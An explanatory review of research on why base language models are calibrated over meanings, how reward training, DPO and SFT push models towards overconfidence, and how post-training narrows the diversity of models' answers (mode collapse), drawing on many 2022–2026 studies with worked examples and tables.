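Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if its loss can't be lowered by any adjustment that raises or lowers the top meaning's probability by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. To see why, suppose the adjustment multiplies that probability by e^τ. The slope of the loss at τ = 0 is confidence minus accuracy, here 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so it is zero only when the two are equal. Because the loss curve is convex, when the slope is zero, changing τ in either direction can't lower the loss.

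Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a shorter argument of the same type in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take every text to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold, and rescale those probabilities. The slope of the loss is then the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training data. A gap of zero is a weaker form of calibration, because it is measured at only one threshold.

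Neither proof shows that real pretraining reaches the point where no such adjustment helps. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it does, because a long training run should pick up any improvement the model could easily learn. This assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor, and earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of it. But it does require the test questions to resemble some part of the pretraining text. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, probably fails this condition, so the theory probably doesn't cover it.

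### Why the model has to foresee its answer

The proof also holds for any way of grouping answers, including absurd ones, so it alone can't explain why models are calibrated over meanings. Whether they are depends on which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has named any city.

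To do this, the model needs an estimate of g, the probability that its answer will end up with the top meaning, given what it has written so far. The adjustment then multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (e^τ − 1) · g

and rescales. In the example, e^τ is 0.64 and the top meaning is Paris. An answer that opens with "Paris" is settled (g = 1), so that token gets a factor of 0.64. "Rome" rules Paris out (g = 0) and gets a factor of 1. "The" leaves the matter open (g = 0.7) and gets 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" has lost 14% of its probability, "Rome" has gained a third and "The" is back where it started. If the model does open with "The", it makes the correction later, at the word that names the city.

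Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the whole adjustment, given g. This shows that a network can easily represent the correction, but not that training will find it. Their full claim, that a base model is calibrated over meanings if it can predict its own answers from the question alone, therefore remains a conjecture. The model can make this prediction without knowing which answer is right.

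### Testing the conjecture

The conjecture leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Training with a reward or with DPO can break this calibration, though the theory doesn't imply that it must. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, can break calibration even in base models, because the model often can't predict what answer its working will lead to.

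Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each question they gave the model five worked examples, sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence.

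Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single word or a full sentence. This held even for mathematics problems that they had to answer without any working. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This differs from calibration on multiple-choice questions, which earlier studies found can improve with a base model's size.

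Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The most informative comparison is the Mistral-7B lineage, where calibration was poor after DPO but not after SFT. SFT also changes a model's behaviour a great deal, so the choice of loss seems to matter more than the amount of change. However, this is only one lineage, and the DPO version had an extra round of training on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

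SFT does not always preserve calibration. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually raised ECE, and in the Tulu 3 models the share of confident answers that were wrong doubled after SFT. These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on text like the training data. SFT trains a model to match demonstrators' replies to their own prompts, and calibration on those replies may not carry over to quiz or exam questions.

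Overtraining may also worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often continue training after the loss on new data has begun to rise, and that these classifiers can be severely overconfident. Repeated passes through a small SFT set could make a language model overconfident too. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that calibration usually worsened with each pass.

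Chain-of-thought reasoning broke calibration on mathematics problems, as predicted, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 are split among different mistakes, confidence is only 60% even though the most common answer is correct. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder mathematics set. Poor calibration in a reasoning model therefore doesn't by itself show that post-training damaged it.

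The last experiment directly tested whether a base model's answers can be predicted before it starts writing them. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. They did this for each model with one-word answers, full sentences and chain-of-thought, for a total of 15 cases. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the add-on predicted its answers well.

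Most of this pattern comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and direct answers, which could differ in calibration for other reasons. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are better evidence because they involved no reasoning, yet the add-on predicted them badly and they were badly calibrated. Someone could also use the test to estimate whether a base model is calibrated on a set of questions without knowing the right answers.

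### What a reward for right answers teaches

A reward for correct answers has a different optimum from the pretraining loss. Take a large set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right for 60% and answer B for 40%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Under the pretraining loss, the average cost is

−0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the true frequency. If training instead pays one point for each right answer, the average reward is

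0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which keeps rising until q = 1. A model that says A 60% of the time is calibrated but right on only 52% of the questions, while one that always says A is right on 60%. The reward therefore pays the model to stop expressing its doubt in how often it gives each answer.

A KL penalty softens this, since its optimum multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β). If the model starts out calibrated, its belief in an answer is both the starting probability and the expected reward. With only two possible answers, the likelier one ends up with these probabilities:

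| Starting belief in the likelier answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.995 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.99997 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.998 | above 0.999999 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99996 | above 0.999999 |

At any positive β, a higher starting belief still gives a higher final probability, so anyone who knew β could in principle work back to the original beliefs. But as β falls, the differences soon become too small to use in practice. At β = 0.02, ten sampled answers to a question will almost certainly be identical whether the starting belief was 60% or 90%, and only the exact token probabilities still separate the two cases. With no penalty, both probabilities become 1, and the original beliefs can't be recovered.

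### Why DPO does not stop at the right confidence

DPO's loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and Huang and colleagues show that this never stops, because the slope is negative at every finite gap. In the table, β is 0.1 and the gap is the gain in log probability since training began:

| Gap | Loss | Factor by which the odds have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.313 | about 22,000 |
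| 20 | 0.127 | about 490 million |
| 50 | 0.007 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

The loss can still fall by more than half after the odds have shifted by a factor of 22,000. But the table overstates the danger for long answers. A gap of 10 spread evenly over 100 tokens changes the odds by only about 10% per token, and may affect tone or formatting more than facts.

When every rater prefers the same response, DPO's objective sets no upper limit on the odds of that response over the other. When raters disagree, the optimal odds are finite but can still be extreme. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the model started with equal probabilities for the two. DPO then fits the raters' choices best when the odds of A over B are 1.5^(1/β), or about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. At that point, the preference rate implied by the model matches the raters' 60%, but the model gives A 98% of the probability that A and B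 share. This happens because pretraining fits the probabilities of outputs, whereas DPO fits the probability that a person prefers one output to another, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) describe in *Know When You're Wrong*.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that when a model does not know the fact in question, DPO will drive its top token's lead towards infinity. This does not follow from the slope alone, because the slope concerns the gap between two particular answers, which a model can widen in many ways.

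Their experiments support a milder version of the claim. Over ten passes of DPO on Mistral-7B, the top token's average raw-score lead over the runner-up grew from 3.61 to 4.51, and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410. Accuracy also fell by 4.7 points, which accounts for more than a third of the rise in ECE. In Qwen3-8B, the lead stayed at about 2.2.

None of this shows how the network produces the extra confidence. Huang and colleagues saw it appear in the last layers, and Du and colleagues could not attribute it to "entropy neurons", which regulate how widely a model spreads its probability.

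### Grading that pays for guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make some false statements even if its training data contain no errors. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much the data leave out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

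A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text does. It would then no longer be calibrated as a model of text, but its confidence in the answers it did give could still be accurate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same result, observes that post-training tends to reduce false statements while making models less calibrated. Some loss of calibration from saying "I don't know" more often is desirable, but overconfidence is not, because an overconfident model answers when it should express doubt.

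Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument to calibration in general, arguing that training improves what developers measure and that developers rarely measure calibration.

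As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They tested each model with and without a safeguard that had it answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The first results column gives the share of questions answered correctly when the prompt mentioned no scoring rule. The second gives the average score when the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point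 penalty for errors. Each cell shows the result without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their ordinary accuracy scores, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, and would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalties.

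This experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it caused the overconfidence. None of the four models has a public base version for comparison, and the experimenters did not train a model under a different grading rule. The link is most direct in RLVR, where a right-or-wrong check is the reward itself and not just a test of the finished model.

### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

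Xie and colleagues compared the three kinds of objective on one model, Qwen3-4B. They trained separate copies for 1,600 steps each on about 35,000 examples, which covered reading comprehension, common sense, news classification, mathematics and trivia. The examples also included self-evaluation tasks, in which the model judged whether an answer was correct.

For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It paid 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). For tasks with fixed options, the model's confidence was the probability of the option it chose. For open questions, it was the probability of "Yes" when the experimenters asked the model whether its answer was correct. The averages over seven tests were:

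| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT greatly improved both measures, as the theory predicts for a model trained with the pretraining loss on data like the test questions. The SFT setup was unusually favourable, because the self-evaluation examples taught the model directly when its answers were right. But GRPO and DPO training on the same tasks did not improve the measures nearly as much, which suggests that the objective caused the difference.

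The averages do not support the abstract's further claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". ECE fell after both. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. AUROC barely changed after GRPO and fell by 0.02 after DPO. Nearly all of that drop came from GSM8K, where the model got 94% of the problems right, so there were few wrong answers to rank below the right ones.

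The results on trivia questions give better support for the argument about rewards. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. Six of the ten are shown here:

| Group, from least to most confident | SFT: confidence | SFT: accuracy | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 0% | 14% |
| 3 | 23% | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| 5 | 46% | 44% | 1% | 44% |
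| 6 | 64% | 64% | 96% | 67% |
| 8 | 86% | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

After SFT, confidence rises gradually with accuracy, but after GRPO it jumps from 1% for answers that are right 44% of the time to 96% for answers that are right 67% of the time. This is close to the best policy under the reward, where the model says "Yes" whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. In the starting model, the jump came too early, between 24% and 34% accuracy. GRPO moved the threshold to about the right place without restoring the gradations on either side. It also made the model underconfident below the threshold, so a right-or-wrong reward is better described as pushing confidence to extremes than as raising it.

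The experiment supports the account of what each objective favours, but it does not show that training with a reward or DPO spoils a calibrated model, because Xie and colleagues started from the released assistant, which had already been through reinforcement learning. On most of the tests, that model was already at or near 100% confident in nearly all its answers, which left little room for further damage to its calibration.

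## Why do post-trained models give more uniform answers, and does the uniformity begin in the base model?

Rewarding a model for right answers trains it to give its most likely answer every time. On a quiz question, this hides how unsure the model is. When a request has no single right answer, the same pressure can hide how many good answers the model could have given. Someone who repeatedly asks for a joke, a random number or a view on a disputed question may get nearly the same reply each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

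### An early report and its correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply on every run, saying that there is no one answer, and often gave each token in the reply more than 99% probability. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. The post-trained model usually favoured 97, 33 or 42, and gave its top choice a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

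Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the model had moved far from its stock answer. janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of a reply and let the model continue. The model often returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

janus at first blamed RLHF, then added a correction: several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not use RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in this model than in models trained with RLHF, some of which spread their probability more widely than base models did. One of the best-known early cases of mode collapse therefore came from SFT.

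RLHF can also reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for a single text and across different texts. The study found no meaningful difference on general instructions.

### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks that require unpredictable answers. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with Meta's post-trained versions and with three stages of Tulu 3, which starts from the same base models.

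They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, or more. Meta's post-trained version answered "7" most of the time. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have enlarged an existing bias.

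When the models wrote ten random integers in a row, the base models' sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences of this kind do. The post-trained models' sequences most often contained none. People who try to make up random sequences also avoid repeats.

In the games, each model faced an opponent that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its likeliest move. In rock paper scissors, a perfectly random player breaks even. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched one, so a random player would win about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70B models:

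| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu 3, complete | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50 | −38 |

No real opponent can read a model's probabilities, so these scores measure predictability more than skill at the games. Most of the harm to Tulu 3's scores came from SFT in hide and seek and from DPO in rock paper scissors. The post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not show consistently.

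In a small poetry test, West and Potts used four topics and five four-line poems per model on each, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Raters' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). Training on ratings like these would not reward originality.

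### How uniform are open-ended answers?

Yang and Holtzman measure the narrowing token by token in *LLM Probability Concentration*. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens. In one example, it falls from about 12 in a base model to 1.2 after post-training. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 allows about 250,000 continuations, while a factor of 1.2 allows two or three.

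In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gathered open-ended requests from real users and measured how similar whole answers were, both within one model and between models. In their best-known example, answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They labelled what each response compared time to, and found that neither the labels nor several kinds of cluster analysis supported the two-cluster description. They also object to the study's use of similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as a baseline. Two recipes for onion soup resemble each other more than either resembles a love poem, even if very different cooks wrote them. Some excess similarity remained with a stricter baseline, but much of the original effect came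 from the answers sharing a prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Answers to the same prompt resemble one another both before and after post-training. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained versions on the same prompts controls for this baseline similarity.

### The Olmo 3 study

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes this comparison with 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three are from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three are from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, are trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with different rewards.

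The researchers used 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning. A separate network then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the average distance between the 16 embeddings served as the main measure of diversity. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

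| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Olmo 3's developers started SFT for the Instruct line from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Training on another 2.2 million examples raised this to 62%, so the second round of SFT restored some of the diversity that the first had removed.

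Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The roughly 2.3 million Think examples contain reasoning and answers written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples come from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the Instruct data also leave out written reasoning, among other differences. Retraining a collapsed model may also restore some variety whatever the data. The researchers did not vary the number of sources while holding everything else fixed.

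A simpler explanation for DPO's small effect in the Think line is that SFT had left little variety for it to remove. When nearly all of a model's answers are alike, the preferred and rejected answers are probably both close to what it already writes.

The six RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's diversity largely because training had changed their answers so little. On GSM8K, they got 50% to 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An automated judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. The reward also made some difference. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

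Post-trained models' answers become more alike in meaning, not in wording. On story prompts, the Think model used a much wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were closer in meaning, with an average distance of 0.20 compared with 0.54. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, but someone who samples many stories gets variations on a few.

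The Think line lost the most diversity on questions where people disagree, with drops of 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA. Its answers to PRISM prompts still sometimes contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or inconsistency.

To test whether written reasoning itself causes the uniformity, the researchers made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a programming test. Diversity did not change on nearly every task, but it rose slightly for stories and for instructions with checkable constraints. The loss of diversity therefore comes from the model's weights, not the format of its replies. This one failed change does not establish the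 abstract's broader claim that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity in other models.

### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers also become less varied, and that loss of variety is not a problem. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones.

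Suppose a base model's answers have an average distance of 0.30, and its correct answers 0.14. After post-training, the figures are 0.10 and 0.06. Total diversity has fallen by 0.20 and diversity among correct answers by 0.08. So 40% of the loss is narrowing among right answers, and the rest comes from wrong answers disappearing. The real shares were:

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
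|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

IFEval counts an answer as correct if it meets constraints such as a required format, so correct answers can differ in almost everything else, but most of that variety disappeared. In programming, the loss looks mostly harmless by this measure, but the measure relies on general-purpose embeddings, which may miss differences between programs. When the researchers compared the programs' structure instead, the Think model's correct solutions to HumanEval were much alike, with an average distance of 0.53. The base and RL-Zero models' correct solutions were far apart, at 0.89, but that figure comes from MBPP rather than HumanEval.

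Narrowing among right answers has a practical cost when people sample a model several times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that gap reflects the Think model's higher starting point, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, against 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question tests. (Whether less variety also puts some correct answers out of reach is a separate matter, which depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right.)

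### Objectives that favour a single answer

A weak KL penalty turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularization, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A reward model rarely gives two good stories the same score, so the objective favors one even when the difference is noise.

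GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the direction of the KL penalty, which people often blame for uniform answers, does not solve the problem. The usual "reverse" form heavily penalizes a model for producing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but only lightly for dropping text that is likely under it. The "forward" form has the opposite emphasis, so it might seem to protect variety, but it also tends to set a target concentrated on one kind of answer. A better training algorithm would only reach that target more reliably.

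*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and argues that the penalty only works against it. The mathematics is the same in both accounts.

Neither account predicts the Olmo 3 results well. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty, so its optimum should be the least varied of any. Yet this stage slightly increased diversity in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty let the model recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. The results also show that real training can stop far from the optimum. The theory fits better where the reward is a right-or-wrong check and the model's answers still vary before reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, for example, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base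 model's.

### Raters' preference for typical text

The mathematics explains why small differences in reward matter so much, but not which answers get the higher reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text seems truer and better to them when it is easy to process.

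To test whether people prefer typical answers, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both far from zero.

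They then write the reward as

reward = true quality + α · log(reference probability)

(leaving out a noise term) and put it into the formula for the optimum. Among answers of equal quality, the result is

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes the common answers more common. Take three equally good jokes, with α set to 0.1 for illustration:

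| | Reference probability | β = 0.1 (γ = 2) | β = 0.02 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 66% | 95% |
| Joke B | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Joke C | 20% | 11% | 0.4% |

The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured it per token and on HelpSteer's rating scale, while the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer and the scale of a particular reward model. The estimate is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much collapse it causes.

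If the account is right, post-trained models should settle on answers that the base model already ranked highly. This fits West and Potts's finding about the number 7. It fits text-davinci-002 less well, because that model's ranking of random numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's, except that both ranked 42 highly. Raters' bias also cannot directly explain why the Think line lost most of its variety in SFT, which involves no ratings.

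### SFT copies the variety of its examples

A model that matched its training examples perfectly would be exactly as varied as they are. Skobelev and colleagues show how far an imperfect model can depart from this, and in which direction. They measure uniformity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C = Σ (probability of each answer)²

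C is 0.25 for four equally likely answers and 0.5 for two. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the target, meaning the people or texts the model should match. An R of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, an R of 2 means it has half as many effective choices, and an R below 1 means it is more varied than the target.

Fine-tuning on limited data can leave a model's answers too uniform or too varied. If people split evenly between two survey answers, C is 0.5. A model trained on one small sample might learn a 70–30 split, and a model trained on another might learn 30–70. The two splits average to the correct one, but each model has a C of 0.58 and is too uniform. If people instead split 90–10, C is 0.82. A model that has barely begun to learn might still give both answers equally often, so its C is 0.5, its R is 0.61, and it is too varied.

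Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities (C) of the model and target can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence between them. If the divergence is 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1. So with enough data and a model able to fit it, SFT must bring the variety of the model's answers close to that of the examples.

Before further fine-tuning, three of four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large opinion surveys, meaning their answers coincided much more often than those of real respondents. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 relative to accepted human solutions, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people do. Fine-tuning on human data moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

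These results fit the Olmo 3 study. The Think line was trained to match two models that had already been post-trained, so it may have inherited their uniformity. If preference training had narrowed those models' answers, SFT on the answers could pass along the effects of raters' taste without involving any raters.

### Metaphors that the base model already favours

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the uniformity begins in pretraining and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models at each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning increased the similarity only slightly. The requests with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same as those with the most uniform answers at the end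 of post-training. They left base models out of this comparison because base models need different prompts, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or the base models already had it.

To find out, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and 30 example metaphors, which taught it the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the examples used the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common, and the model could not have copied it from the examples.

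Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data and measured how often the model reused its image. An image that was already the model's most common appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, while one that had been the sixth most common appeared in 1% to 12%. They also tried food images that the model had never used, such as time as a sandwich. None of these became common, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors for time.

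Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, though their own follow-up shows that it can introduce it. The model learned a food metaphor for time after five to seven copies of the same metaphor were included in a training set of roughly a thousand examples. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that SFT needs far fewer examples to teach an image the base model already tends to produce than to teach a new one.

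They also looked for convergence in base models without any fine-tuning. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. The table gives the most common image for each topic with this opening:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
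|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time is an extreme case, since the favourite image on the other four topics usually made up less than half of the answers. The favourites also changed with training. After the fine-tuning that included food metaphors, Llama's favourite for nostalgia was a photograph instead of a time machine, and its favourite for language was a map instead of a bridge. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several sets of favourites, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears.

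### One distribution out of many

An experiment in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* supports that suggestion. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a digit, and introduced each in 100 ways, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to formal phrasings. The base versions of Olmo 2 and Tulu 3 gave very different spreads of answers depending on the introduction. For instance, answers peaked at 7 with one wording and at 1 with another. After SFT, every wording gave nearly the same spread, which closely resembled one the base model had produced under one of the 100 introductions. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated that spread further on its most common answers.

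The resemblance arises partly because the researchers searched 100 candidates for the closest match. On open-ended tasks such as naming a colour, none of the introductions led the base model to a matching spread of answers. The finding that differences between introductions disappear doesn't depend on this search and is the stronger result.

It also reconciles most of what Fortier and colleagues found with the Olmo 3 study. A base model can be uniform in one context and varied in another, because it predicts what different kinds of document would contain. For example, a helpful assistant would probably compare time to a river, while a strange poem could compare it to anything. SFT makes the model write as the assistant in every context, so its answers become uniform even if SFT adds no new preferences. This switch may account for part of the 62% loss in the Think line. Running Olmo 3's base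 model on the same 15 tasks with an assistant-style opening would show how much.

The studies disagree about whether broader fine-tuning data would restore diversity. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse data might not directly solve the problem, but the Olmo 3 Instruct line regained about 40% of the lost diversity after training on broader data. The Olmo 3 result deserves more weight here because it concerns millions of examples, while the metaphor experiments added single sentences to a small set. Fortier and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test broad changes in the data. Post-training data can also be the source of the answers a model favours. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring "Elias/lighthouse" pattern in model-written stories to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

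The base models in the metaphor experiments may already have learned to imitate assistants. Midtraining for Olmo 3's base model included instruction data and other models' reasoning, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converged so readily because its pretraining included similar text. Their convergence after "Sure! Happy to help." could therefore come from other companies' post-training.

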